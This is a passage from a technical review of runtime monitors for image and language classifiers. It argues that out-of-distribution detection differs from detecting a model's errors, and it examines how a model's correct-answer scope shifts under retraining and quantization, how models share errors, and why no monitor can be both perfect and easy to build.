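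To measure the mismatch, Guérin and colleagues simulated the perfect OOD monitor. This was easy because a benchmark records which images belong to its OOD set. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in turn as the in-distribution data, and paired each with nine OOD sets:

- Three sets of novelties came from other datasets with no classes in common. For CIFAR-10, for example, these were CIFAR-100, SVHN and LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes.
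- Three sets of covariate shifts were brightened, blurred and pixelated copies of the test images.
- Three sets of adversarial examples came from standard attack programs called FGSM, DeepFool and PGD.

This gave 27 OOD datasets. The study tested each with two network architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, making 54 scenarios, and scored the simulated monitor on how well it detected the network's errors.

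The monitor missed errors in most scenarios. Its median recall over the 18 novelty scenarios was below 0.93, so in at least half of them it accepted more than 7% of the network's errors. Recall was lower for covariate shifts and adversarial attacks. Precision was always 1 for novelties because a network never gets them right. It was considerably lower for the other two types because the network was right about many of the images that the monitor rejected.

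A perfect OOD monitor misses the network's errors on ordinary images. Suppose a benchmark combines 10,000 ordinary test images, of which the network gets 93% right, with 10,000 novelties, all of which it gets wrong. The monitor catches the 10,000 errors on novelties but misses the 700 on ordinary images, so its recall is 10,000 out of 10,700, or 93%. If the network gets only 73% of the ordinary images right, as on CIFAR-100, the recall falls to 79%.

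These figures also depend on half the images being novelties, which is unlikely in most real systems. If novelties made up 1% of 10,000 images and the network's accuracy on the rest were 93%, the monitor would catch 100 errors and miss 693, a recall of 13%, even though it identified every novelty.

As an example of covariate shift, a test set could combine 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 10,000 copies brightened by a factor of 3, the level used in the experiment. The accuracies in the brightness series imply 630 errors on the originals and 4,480 on the copies. The perfect OOD monitor would reject all the copies, which would catch 88% of the errors but also discard 5,520 correct predictions, so its precision would be 45%.

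### Choosing between monitors

Tests of OOD detection might still be useful for choosing a monitor if they ranked monitors in the same order as tests of error detection. Guérin and colleagues checked this with six existing monitors. Two, Mahalanobis and Outside-the-Box, use the network's internal features. The other four use its output scores: maximum softmax probability (MSP, the probability the network gives its top class), the energy score, and a version of each combined with a technique called ReAct. For each pair of monitors, the researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to see whether one did consistently better across the 54 scenarios.

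Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall at detecting errors, but not at detecting OOD inputs. The benefit of adding ReAct was also clearest in the tests on errors. Five of the six monitors need a threshold, and the researchers gave each the one that maximised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Finding that threshold requires labels, so these results compare the monitors at their best and do not predict how they would perform in use.

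*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), published in the same month, makes a similar argument. It compares MSP with GradNorm, a score computed from the network's gradients, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on four sets of novelties. The measure is the share of novelties a monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the in-distribution images. MSP was 27.54% worse than GradNorm when all the ImageNet validation images counted as in-distribution, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did.

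The reversal probably occurs because MSP tends to be low on images the network misclassifies. To accept 95% of all the validation images, an engineer has to set the threshold low enough to accept many of these misclassified images, which also lets novel images through. The usual test therefore penalises MSP for giving low scores to misclassified images. In further tests with 45 classifiers and eight datasets, Zhu and colleagues found that MSP, a simple baseline, often matched or beat more recent methods, and concluded that the field may have overestimated its progress.

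Averly and Chao also found that MSP often detected misclassified images better than more advanced methods did, both in-distribution and covariate-shifted. The best method for detecting novelties was not consistently the best for either kind of misclassified image, and it could change with the classifier.

Training a network for OOD detection can make its errors harder to detect. *OpenMix* (2023) found that popular OOD methods were often useless or harmful for detecting misclassified in-distribution images. One of these methods is outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain on a collection of unrelated images. The paper adds that networks are typically more confident on in-distribution images they misclassify than on OOD images, so a monitor can detect OOD images well and still miss the errors. According to *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026), current evaluation metrics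 still largely treat in-distribution errors and OOD inputs separately.

### Reasons to reject unfamiliar inputs anyway

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should test monitors on errors because the labels in benchmarks make this easy, but images from a working system don't come with labels. If a delivery company starts flying drones in a new country, it knows that the new images come from a different place, so it can measure how many of them an OOD detector flags. To measure how many of the network's errors the detector flags, the company would first have to label the images. OOD detection is therefore easier to evaluate in practice, but a high score only shows that the detector recognises images from the new country, where the network may work perfectly well.

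A stronger defence is that nobody has tested the model on unfamiliar inputs. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, build this caution into a calculation. They work at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, and their example is a network that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. Let p_in be the probability of a dangerous failure on those streets, and p_out the probability that someone uses the network elsewhere. The network could face endless kinds of input elsewhere, and engineers cannot test it on a representative sample of them, so Kläs and colleagues assume that it always fails there. The overall probability of failure is then at most

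p_in × (1 − p_out) + p_out

Suppose the safety target is a failure probability of 0.002. If the network is never used outside Germany, testers can show with 99.99% confidence that it meets the target as long as it misses fewer than 149 stop signs in 100,000 test images. If p_out is 0.0005, use outside Germany takes up a quarter of the permitted risk, so testers must show that p_in is no more than about 0.0015.

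The assumption that the network always fails outside Germany is a worst case. Many French stop signs look much like German ones, and the network may recognise them. But without test results from France, an engineer cannot justify a lower failure rate. An OOD monitor can likewise reject unfamiliar inputs because there is no evidence about them, whether or not the model would be right.

Dario and colleagues defend their OOD monitor on these grounds. They call it precautionary and tolerate its rejection of many correct predictions on corrupted images because they expect such images to be rare. In the heaviest artificial fog, their figures imply that it rejected 96% of the detector's errors and 94% of its correct predictions. This is close to switching the detector off in fog, which may be reasonable for an aircraft that can land by other means but would suit the drone looking for an emergency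 landing spot much less well. By design, the monitor also accepts the detector's errors on in-distribution inputs.

OOD detection has uses besides rejecting predictions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes it as one part of runtime monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, the model's outputs and the safety argument. The detector should catch gradual shifts in the data as well as single unusual inputs, and an alert can lead developers to retrain the model or revise its safety case, including the ODD. Such an alert can be useful even when the model is right, because it shows that the system now receives inputs its tests did not cover.

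Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD data when testing a monitor's ability to detect errors, and note that researchers who study error detection rarely do so.

### What OOD detectors respond to

Guérin and colleagues think that identifying inputs outside D_ID is the wrong goal for a monitor. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (ICML 2025), Li, Lu and colleagues accept that goal but argue that the usual detectors are not suited to it.

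Most of these detectors rely on a classifier trained only on in-distribution classes. Some measure how far an input's features are from those of the training images, and others measure how uncertain the classifier's prediction is. But inputs from the training distribution can also have unusual features or uncertain labels, and inputs from a different distribution may have neither.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test images from these classes correctly. When they gave it images of dogs, the features it computed overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance between features, separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training only required the network to distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks, so it did not have to learn the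 difference between cats and dogs.

A better way of measuring distance cannot fully solve this problem. Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both in-distribution and OOD images, information a real detector would not have. It still could not separate the two groups completely on difficult datasets. Separation improved only slowly with model size. Even with features from the largest model they tested, which had been pre-trained on internet-scale data, the linear classifier's AUROC was below 0.95.

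Detectors based on confidence can mistake ambiguous images for out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects and have more than one reasonable label, so a classifier is often unsure about them although they come from the same source as its training data. These detectors separated such photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. They can also miss OOD images, because the classifier was as confident on pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of its classes, as on ordinary ImageNet images.

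Some of these failures also matter for error detection. The dogs are outside both D_ID and D_f, so a detector that misses them fails by either standard. Flagging a photograph with several objects is a false alarm in OOD detection, but a monitor should flag it if the classifier has chosen a wrong label. Confidence is therefore a better guide to errors than to OOD inputs in these cases, which fits what Zhu and colleagues found about MSP.

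Modelling the training distribution directly does not always avoid the problem, as a simple example from Li and colleagues shows. Each input is a single number. In-distribution inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that matches the first curve exactly treats −2.5 as more suspicious than 2, although OOD inputs tend to be larger. Its AUROC is 0.86, while treating larger numbers as more suspicious gives 0.92. To do this well, a detector needs some information about the OOD inputs, which a description of the training data cannot supply.

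Better OOD detection can also reduce the model scope. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure, it detected most kinds of novelty better, but its accuracy on covariate-shifted images fell by more than 10%. They conclude that developers must choose between detecting such shifts and classifying the shifted images correctly. Like Guérin and colleagues, Li and colleagues would often prefer a correct answer to an alarm for noisy images or scans from a different hospital. For true OOD detection, they call for new methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

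### Disagreement over the terms

Guérin and colleagues treat OOD and OMS detection as two ways of evaluating any monitor. The MSP monitor, for example, is not inherently an OOD or OMS monitor.

Dario and colleagues use the same terms, OOD and OMS, for kinds of monitor, sorted by what the monitor observes. An OOD monitor may use only the input and related data, such as an image's brightness, while an OMS monitor uses the model's internal features or output. They draw the line there because an anomaly in the internal features could come from an unusual input or from the model processing an ordinary one incorrectly, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two. Under this scheme, MSP, the energy score and most other methods published as OOD detectors are OMS monitors.

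Valentin and colleagues also sort monitors by what each monitor observes, but they assign the names differently. They follow EASA guidance, which separates monitoring of a model's input, output and internal representation of the situation. Their definition of "out-of-model-scope" concerns the features a network has identified.

| What the monitor observes | Guérin and colleagues | Dario and colleagues | Valentin and colleagues |
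|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | not covered | ODD | ODD |
| The image's general properties | either, depending on the test | OOD | ODD |
| The model's internal features | either, depending on the test | OMS | OMS |
| Disagreement between several models' outputs | either, depending on the test | OMS | OOD |

Sorting monitors by what they observe helps an engineer combine them, because monitors that use different information are more likely to catch different errors. But under this scheme, being an OMS monitor doesn't indicate how closely a monitor matches the perfect monitor m*_f. A simple brightness check might match it better on some images than a monitor that uses the network's features. Dario and colleagues partly acknowledge this by insisting that OMS monitors be tested on the model's errors, and they score all three kinds of monitor that way in their own experiment.

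Kläs and colleagues use "scope" in another sense. Their "target application scope", which they treat as another name for the operational design domain (ODD), is the set of conditions in which developers intend to use a model. A French stop sign is outside the target application scope of their network, which is intended for use in Germany, but if the network recognises it, the sign is inside the model scope.

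## Why each model has its own set

Retraining changes the model f but not the oracle function Ω or the input space X, so an input can enter or leave the scope D_f even though neither the input nor its correct answer has changed. Guérin and colleagues say that a network with a different architecture or different weights will "likely" have a different scope, and so a different perfect monitor. The scope can also stay the same, because two networks with different weights can give the same answer to every input. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer along with their connections changes the weights but none of the outputs.

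Two scopes can differ only on inputs where the models give different answers. If f is right about x and g is wrong, then f(x) = Ω(x) and g(x) ≠ Ω(x), so f(x) ≠ g(x). When there are only two classes and every input belongs to one of them, one of two disagreeing models must be right, so the inputs on which they disagree are exactly those in one scope but not the other. With three or more classes, two models can disagree and both be wrong. If f classifies a picture of a frog as a ship and g classifies it as a truck, the picture is outside both scopes.

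### How far two scopes can differ

Every input that lies in only one of the two scopes is an error of one of the models. If both have accuracy a, each is wrong on a share 1 − a of the inputs, so their scopes can differ on at most

2(1 − a)

of them. Two models with 95% accuracy can therefore differ in scope on up to 10% of inputs. They reach this limit if they have no errors in common, which is possible only when a is at least 1/2. Below that, the two sets of errors are too large to avoid overlapping. In the eight-input example, f and g each have an accuracy of 75%, so the limit is 50%. They share no errors, and their scopes differ on x1, x4, x5 and x8, which is half of the inputs.

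Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, prove a version of this bound for yes-or-no predictions. If the best model has error rate R and another model's error rate is at most ε higher, the two can disagree on at most a fraction 2R + ε of the cases. The paper's example has 100 data points and four linear classifiers, each wrong on a different 25 points. Any two classifiers disagree on 50 points, the most the bound allows, and every point is outside exactly one of the four scopes.

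*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) states the same limit in terms of overlap. If two models both have accuracy a, the share of inputs that both get right lies between 2a − 1 (or zero, if negative) and a. Two models with 60% accuracy might both be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the inputs.

If two models with accuracies a and b made statistically independent errors, their scopes would differ on a share a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) of inputs. For two models with 95% accuracy, this is 9.5%, close to the 10% maximum, because two small sets of errors rarely overlap by chance.

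### Retrained and updated image classifiers

In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared pairs of image classifiers and counted the images that one model got right and the other got wrong. They call an image a negative flip if the old model was right and the new one is wrong, and a positive flip in the opposite case. One pair was two ResNet-152 networks trained on the same ImageNet images from different random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the validation images.

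Models misclassify different images because training starts with random weights and adjusts them step by step. Many settings of the weights give almost the same average error, and separate runs end at different settings. Researchers call such a training procedure underspecified because the data and the accuracy target do not determine which model it produces.

The table shows five of Yan and colleagues' updates, with figures as percentages of the test images. The positive flips are calculated from the error rates and negative flips that Yan and colleagues report. The last column gives what the difference in scope would be if errors were independent.

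| Update | Accuracy, old and new | Negative flips | Positive flips | Scopes differ on | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained a second time | 69.8, 69.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.8 | 42.2 |
| ResNet-18 replaced by ResNet-50 | 69.8, 74.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 14.2 | 40.5 |
| ResNet-18 replaced by DenseNet-161 | 69.8, 77.1 | 4.0 | 11.4 | 15.4 | 39.3 |
| Twice as many training images | 71.4, 76.4 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 12.9 | 38.7 |
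| 1,000 classes instead of 500 | 80.7, 76.4 | 8.1 | 3.7 | 11.8 | 33.8 |

In the first row, about 3,200 of the 50,000 validation images left the scope and almost as many entered it. The number of correct answers changed by only about 25, so the two accuracy figures were practically the same.

A more accurate model still gets some images wrong that a less accurate one gets right. These errors are called negative flips. ResNet-50 was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than ResNet-18, but negative flips made up 4.9% of the whole set. Replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, with ResNet-152 still produced about 3% negative flips.

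The last row uses only images from the original 500 classes. Adding classes gives a model more ways to misclassify these images, and here 8% of them dropped out of its scope.

Starting from the same weights does not prevent flips either. Yan and colleagues trained two networks on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, starting both from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The error rates were similar, 40.7% for the first network and 41.1% for the second, but 7.8% of the images were negative flips.

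An image can also stay in the scope while copies of it, slightly altered to fool the model, fall out. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls this a robustness negative flip.

Developers can make two scopes more alike. Yan and colleagues trained a new ResNet-18 to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on the images that the old one had classified correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.35%, and the new network's error rate rose only slightly, from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging 16 networks for both the old and the new model reduced the flips further, to 1.7%, and lowered the error rate, but running 16 networks takes too much computation for most large systems.

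### Choosing among near-best models

Yan and colleagues compared particular pairs of networks. Marx and colleagues asked how much the predictions could change if a developer chose any other model that was nearly as accurate as the best one. They use the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where such models make conflicting predictions.

Integer programming, a method for finding the exact optimum of a problem with yes-or-no variables, made it possible to search all the candidate linear classifiers. One dataset analyzed this way, from a study of the COMPAS risk score used in American courts, records whether defendants were arrested again. The best linear classifier was wrong on 32.7% of the training cases. Among the classifiers whose error rate was at most one percentage point higher, the one that differed most from the best gave the opposite prediction for 17% of people. For 44% of people,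 at least one of these classifiers disagreed with the best one.

Since the outcome is yes or no, every such disagreement is also a difference in scope. For 44% of the people, whether the prediction is right depends on which near-best classifier the developer chose. Across eight datasets on rearrest and missed court dates, this share ranged from 4% to 53%. In data on rearrest for violent crime, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

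The 17% is far below the 66% that the bound would allow, because the errors of a linear classifier cannot fall on just any set of inputs. But it is well above the 7% that was the largest disagreement when Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 classifiers with standard software and varied the settings. Only 10% of people received any conflicting prediction in that comparison. Trying a few alternatives can therefore show that the choice of model matters, but a small disagreement among them does not rule out a larger one among models that were not tried.

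### Compressed language models

Developers often shrink a trained model by quantization, which stores its weights with fewer bits. They usually check the result by comparing its accuracy with the original's. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) also counts flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The flip rate is therefore the share of benchmark questions that enter or leave the model's scope.

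Llama2-13b chat scored 53.54% on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question. Compressing its weights from 16 bits to 4 with a method called GPTQ lowered the score by only 0.14 points, but 6.49% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Another 3.5% changed from one wrong answer to another, so 10% of the answers changed. In one test on school mathematics problems, an 8-bit copy of a model from the company Cohere had the same accuracy as the original, 69.522%, but 12.4% of its answers changed between right and wrong.

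Compression repairs about as many wrong answers as it damages right ones, even though a changed right answer is always wrong and a changed wrong answer may still be wrong. Dutta and colleagues explain this balance by the gap between the probabilities of a model's first and second choices. A small disturbance is more likely to reverse a narrow gap, and in Llama2-13b chat the gap averaged 0.72 when the answer was right and 0.44 when it was wrong. The 4-bit copy changed 14.4% of the wrong answers but only 6.1% of the right ones. Nearly half of the changed wrong answers became right, compared with the third expected by chance.

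How many answers change depends heavily on the method and the model. With 8-bit weights, GPTQ flipped only 0.43% of the same model's answers. Larger models generally had fewer answers flipped, though 4-bit GPTQ flipped 4.3% of Llama2-70b chat's answers.

Newer and smaller models behave similarly. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested Qwen3-0.6B on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. An 8-bit copy scored 49.5% and the original 49.6%, but they gave different answers to 5.0% of the questions. A 6-bit copy scored 49.8% and differed from the 8-bit copy on 15.8%. The two disagreement rates include questions that both versions got wrong, so they are upper limits on the change in scope.

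Developers can predict the number of changed outputs without labels. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) studied 802 compressed or disturbed copies of 19 language models. The share of positions at which a copy's most probable token (a word or piece of a word) changed was close to the total variation distance between the copy's and the original's probabilities, with a median ratio of 1.05. This result applies to single tokens, and developers cannot use it to determine how many complete answers became right or wrong.

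Rababah and colleagues directly measured how much the scopes of four language models overlap with those of their compressed copies. The highest overlap they report is 68.2%, on a set of science questions, and they treat the remaining 31.8% as the flip rate. But that remainder includes the questions both versions got wrong, which did not flip. Given the accuracies they report, 80.8% for the original and 71.0% for the copy, the scopes differ on 15.4% of the questions. Some of the accuracies are also surprising. An 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 17 points below the original on the same test, a far larger loss than Dutta and colleagues usually found at 8 bits.

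### Errors that models share

All these scopes overlap more than they would if the models' errors were independent. In the table of image classifiers, the scopes differ on only 30% to 39% as many images as would be expected with independent errors. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the models having learned from the same data.

A common way to express the overlap is Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

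κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical scopes. The two ResNet-152 networks were both right or both wrong on 89.6% of the images, compared with 66.0% expected by chance, so kappa is about 0.69. Geirhos and colleagues introduced this use of kappa in 2020 and called it error consistency.

Error consistency does not account for which wrong answers the models give. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), Goel and colleagues (2025) developed a different measure of similarity for this reason and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The omission does not matter for comparing scopes, because an input that two models get wrong is outside both scopes whether or not their answers match.

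Comparing two models' answers does not reveal an error when both give the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues examined 71 language models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choices would have matched 33% and 13% of the time. Matches were more frequent between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

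*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much scopes can differ and how much they overlap. The best of the 15 models it tested answered 90.5% of the questions correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so nearly 8% of the questions were outside the best model's scope but inside another's. All 15 failed on the remaining 1.6%. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have failed on only about 0.003% of the questions, even with each model right just half the time.

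A user who did not know the right answers could not easily exploit the differences between models. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, worse than the best model alone. Khan and T found a similar result with copies of a single model. Disagreement between the 8-bit copy and the best of the lower-precision copies detected errors with an AUROC of 0.684, only slightly better than the 0.682 from the spread of the 8-bit copy's own probabilities, which requires no second copy.

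Models also make similar errors when answers are numerical. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event gives every sensible forecast a large error.

Whether the overlap between two models' scopes is surprising depends on what it is compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that apparent excess agreement between models could almost disappear with a different definition of independence or a different choice of models and questions. If every model gets the easy half of a test right and guesses on the hard half with a 50% chance of being right, two such models have 75% accuracy, and their scopes differ on 25% of the questions. The simple formula for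 independence predicts 37.5%. The models' guesses are unrelated, but they seem to share errors because the same questions are hard for both.

Wrong labels have a similar effect, since two models that both give the true class of a mislabelled image will appear to share an error. These effects do not change how many inputs two measured scopes differ on, but they affect what one can conclude about the cause.

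### What to recheck after an update

A monitor that matches one model perfectly can fail on another. In the eight-input example, m*_f rejects x4 and x8. If an engineer replaces f with g and keeps the monitor, it will reject two correct answers and accept both of g's errors, on x1 and x5, so its recall will fall from 100% to zero.

That is the worst case, but the loss is considerable even for two runs of the same training procedure. A perfect monitor for the first ResNet-18 in the table, if used on the second, would miss all the negative flips, which make up 21% of the second network's errors, and would reject 9% of its correct answers. A list of the first network's failures would also be out of date, since the second network would get about a fifth of the listed inputs right, and about a fifth of its own failures would be missing from the list.

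Retraining creates a further problem for many real monitors because they take their measurements from inside the model. The monitor that Dario and colleagues attached to their runway detector stores the range of internal feature values from the detector's correct training detections. After retraining, the same image may produce quite different values, so an engineer has to rebuild those ranges. A monitor that checks only image brightness would still reject the same images, but the share of errors among them could change, so an engineer would have to measure its recall and precision again.

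A confidence threshold chosen for one model may not suit another, even if both have the same scope. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example of two classifiers that make identical yes-or-no predictions but estimate the same person's risk at 9.3% and 40.0%, respectively. Both predict "no", the first with 90.7% confidence and the second with 60%. A monitor that rejects predictions below 80% confidence would accept the first and reject the second.

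Compressing a model, or retraining it on the same data, does not change D_ID or the perfect OOD monitor m*, though retraining or fine-tuning on new data can. The operational design domain changes only if someone rewrites the specification. This stability saves work, but it also means a test of OOD detection alone would not detect the 6.49% of answers that flipped when Dutta and colleagues compressed Llama2-13b chat.

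Engineers can find out how a scope has changed by labeling only the inputs on which the old and new versions give different answers. For the 4-bit Llama2-13b chat, that is about 10% of the questions. If the two versions give the same answer, the input is in or out of scope just as it was before, even if nobody knows which. This shortcut does not work for the monitor, whose score for a prediction can change even when the prediction does not.

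## Why the set cannot be computed over the whole input space

An input x belongs to D_f if f(x) = Ω(x), so computing the set requires both values for every x in X. A computer can compute f(x) for any image in a fraction of a second, but for most tasks people give to classifiers, there is no comparable way to obtain Ω(x).

### The number of possible images

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. That makes 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible images is

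256^3072 ≈ 10^7398

CIFAR-10 contains labels for 60,000 of the roughly 10^7398 possible 32×32 colour images with 8-bit channels. Most of the others look like noise, but even if only one in 10^7000 were a recognisable picture, there would be about 10^398 such pictures.

Nobody can list f's answers for that many images either. A machine that had classified a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10^26. But a system in use doesn't need the whole list. It can calculate f(x) for each image that arrives from the camera, but it still doesn't have Ω(x). The same is true when X is tiny, as in the example with eight photographs.

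### Completing the missing labels

Known labels do not determine unknown ones unless we assume some connection between them. In the eight-photograph example, the engineer has labels for x2, x3, x6 and x7. Each of the other four photographs shows either a cat or a dog, so there are 2^4 = 16 ways to complete the labels, and each gives f a different scope.

| Unlabelled photographs that f gets right | Ways to complete the labels | f's accuracy on all eight |
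|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 6 | 75% |
| 3 | 4 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 1 | 100% |

The engineer's four labels are consistent with every row. If all 16 completions count equally, f and g each get two of the four unlabelled photographs right on average, the same as random guessing.

This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. For two classes, every learning method has an error rate of 1/2 on inputs outside its training data, averaged equally over every possible labelling of the inputs. Developers often choose between methods by cross-validation, which means testing each on data held back from training and keeping the one that does best. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) describes Wolpert's view that keeping the one that does worst is equally justified.

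The theorem also applies to monitors, because a monitor that learns from labelled examples is itself a classifier, with the classes "f is right" and "f is wrong". If the original task has two classes, any such monitor is wrong on half of the unlabelled inputs, averaged over all labellings. With ten classes, f is wrong on 90% of them on average, so a monitor that rejects everything is usually right, but no score can separate f's errors from its correct answers better than chance.

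The weak point is the equal weighting, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call unmotivated. They argue that it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. It treats the class of each unlabelled photograph as a separate coin toss, but real cats look alike, and classifiers trained on some cats do recognise others. In their view, the theorem still shows that any method of drawing conclusions from data must have some built-in bias about which labellings are plausible. So an engineer can reasonably believe that an unlabelled photograph is in D_f, but this belief rests on an assumption about how labelled and unlabelled photographs are related.

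Such assumptions are least reliable on the inputs the classifier gets wrong, which are the ones a monitor is meant to catch. The classifier was built on the assumption that similar images usually have the same class, and some of its errors occur on images where that assumption fails. A monitor that uses the same notion of similarity is likely to accept those images.

An explicit assumption can still narrow the possibilities. *Certifying the Error-Detection Value of Functional Dependencies without Ground Truth* (2026) studies this for databases, where one entry often determines another, as a postcode determines a town. Suppose ten records share a postcode, seven list Leeds and three list Bradford, and an error detector flags the three. If Leeds is correct, the table has three errors and every flag is right. If Bradford is correct, it has seven errors and every flag is wrong. An analyst who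 assumes at most six errors can exclude the second case and conclude that the flags are right, but an analyst who allows seven cannot, even with the same records.

### Turning a monitor into a classifier

If Ω were exact and easy to compute, a system could use it directly and would not need f. With two classes, a monitor is as hard to build as Ω, even though it only has to judge f's answer rather than produce one.

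To see this, build a new classifier h that keeps f's answer when the monitor accepts it and switches to the other class when the monitor rejects it. Suppose that f is wrong on 5% of inputs. The monitor misses some of these errors, amounting to 2% of all inputs, and raises false alarms on another 2%. For 1,000 inputs, the results are:

| | Monitor accepts, h keeps the answer | Monitor rejects, h switches it |
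|---|---|---|
| f right | 930, still right | 20, now wrong |
| f wrong | 20, still wrong | 30, now right |

The new classifier is wrong on 40 inputs, or 4%. These are exactly the inputs on which the monitor made a mistake, so in general

error rate of h = missed errors + false alarms = error rate of the monitor

where each term is a share of all inputs. It also works in reverse. Given any two-class classifier h, a monitor that rejects f's answer whenever h disagrees with it has the same error rate as h. Every monitor for f therefore corresponds to one classifier, and the perfect monitor m*_f corresponds to Ω. Anyone who could build m*_f for a two-class task would have solved the task.

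Switching improves on f only if more than half of the monitor's rejections are real errors. In the example, 30 out of 50 are. This is hard to achieve when f is good. If f always picks the more probable of two classes, given all the information in the image, its answer has at most a 50% chance of being wrong on any input. No monitor with the same information can have an expected precision above 50%. A higher precision means that the monitor has information f lacks, or that f uses its own information poorly.

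In *CheXbreak*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2021) studied ten leading chest X-ray models that give a yes-or-no answer for each of five conditions. For each model and condition, they trained a second program to predict the model's errors from its output and from details such as the patient's age and sex. These programs ranked errors well, with an average AUROC of 0.88. Yet reversing the answers that seemed most likely to be wrong raised the models' F1 scores by only 0.002 on average, and by 0.008 for the condition that benefited most. An AUROC of 0.88 does not ensure that most of the highest-ranked answers are errors, because there are many more correct answers than errors. They therefore propose reversing answers only if, on labelled data, more than half of the reversed answers were wrong and the reversals corrected at least as many answers as they spoiled among patients who have the condition.

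With more than two classes, learning that f's answer is wrong no longer reveals the right one. In a ten-class task, a rejection leaves nine candidates. If h picks one of the nine at random, even a perfect monitor lowers a 5% error rate to only about 4.4%. The imperfect monitor in the table would raise it to 6.7%, because for every 1,000 inputs h would replace 20 correct answers with wrong ones and fix only three or four errors.

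A perfect monitor for one f can be much less capable than Ω. If f is wrong on every input, its perfect monitor can reject everything without examining the input. But a general method for building perfect monitors would still solve the task. The scope of a classifier that always answers "cat" is the set of all cat pictures, so its perfect monitor is a perfect cat detector. Building a monitor like this for each class on the list would yield Ω for every image that belongs to one of those classes.

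Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a related result that holds for any number of classes. It concerns attackers who may alter an image x by up to a distance ε. Suppose that a detector classifies the original x correctly and, for every altered copy within ε, either gives the correct class or rejects the copy. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never rejects and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

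1. If the detector accepts the altered image, use its class.
2. If the detector rejects it, search for an accepted image within ε/2 of the altered one, and use the class of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original x is within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any other image found this way is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector classifies it correctly too. When the detector rejects the input, the class of the nearby image therefore gives the correct answer. For a neural network the search is far too slow to be practical, but the result gives researchers a way to judge claims about detectors. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. Later tests broke many of these defences completely.

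An inaccurate monitor can still be useful, because a system need not switch the answers the monitor rejects. Suppose that f is wrong on 50 inputs in 1,000, and a monitor catches 45 of these errors but also rejects 150 correct answers. The monitor's error rate is 15.5%, three times that of f, and switching every rejected answer would give the system that same error rate. But of the 805 answers the monitor accepts, only five are wrong, or 0.6%. If a person can check the other 195, this may be a very good monitor. The derivation rules out a monitor that is both easy to obtain and nearly always right, but not one that mostly makes the less harmful kind of mistake.

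### Learning from correct examples alone

Guérin and colleagues describe the usual monitor as a one-class classifier, which developers fit to the network's training data without any examples of unsafe inputs. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a similar restriction for language models. They ask whether a program that learns only from correct statements can detect whether a model hallucinates. They define a model as hallucinating if it can produce any statement outside the set of correct ones.

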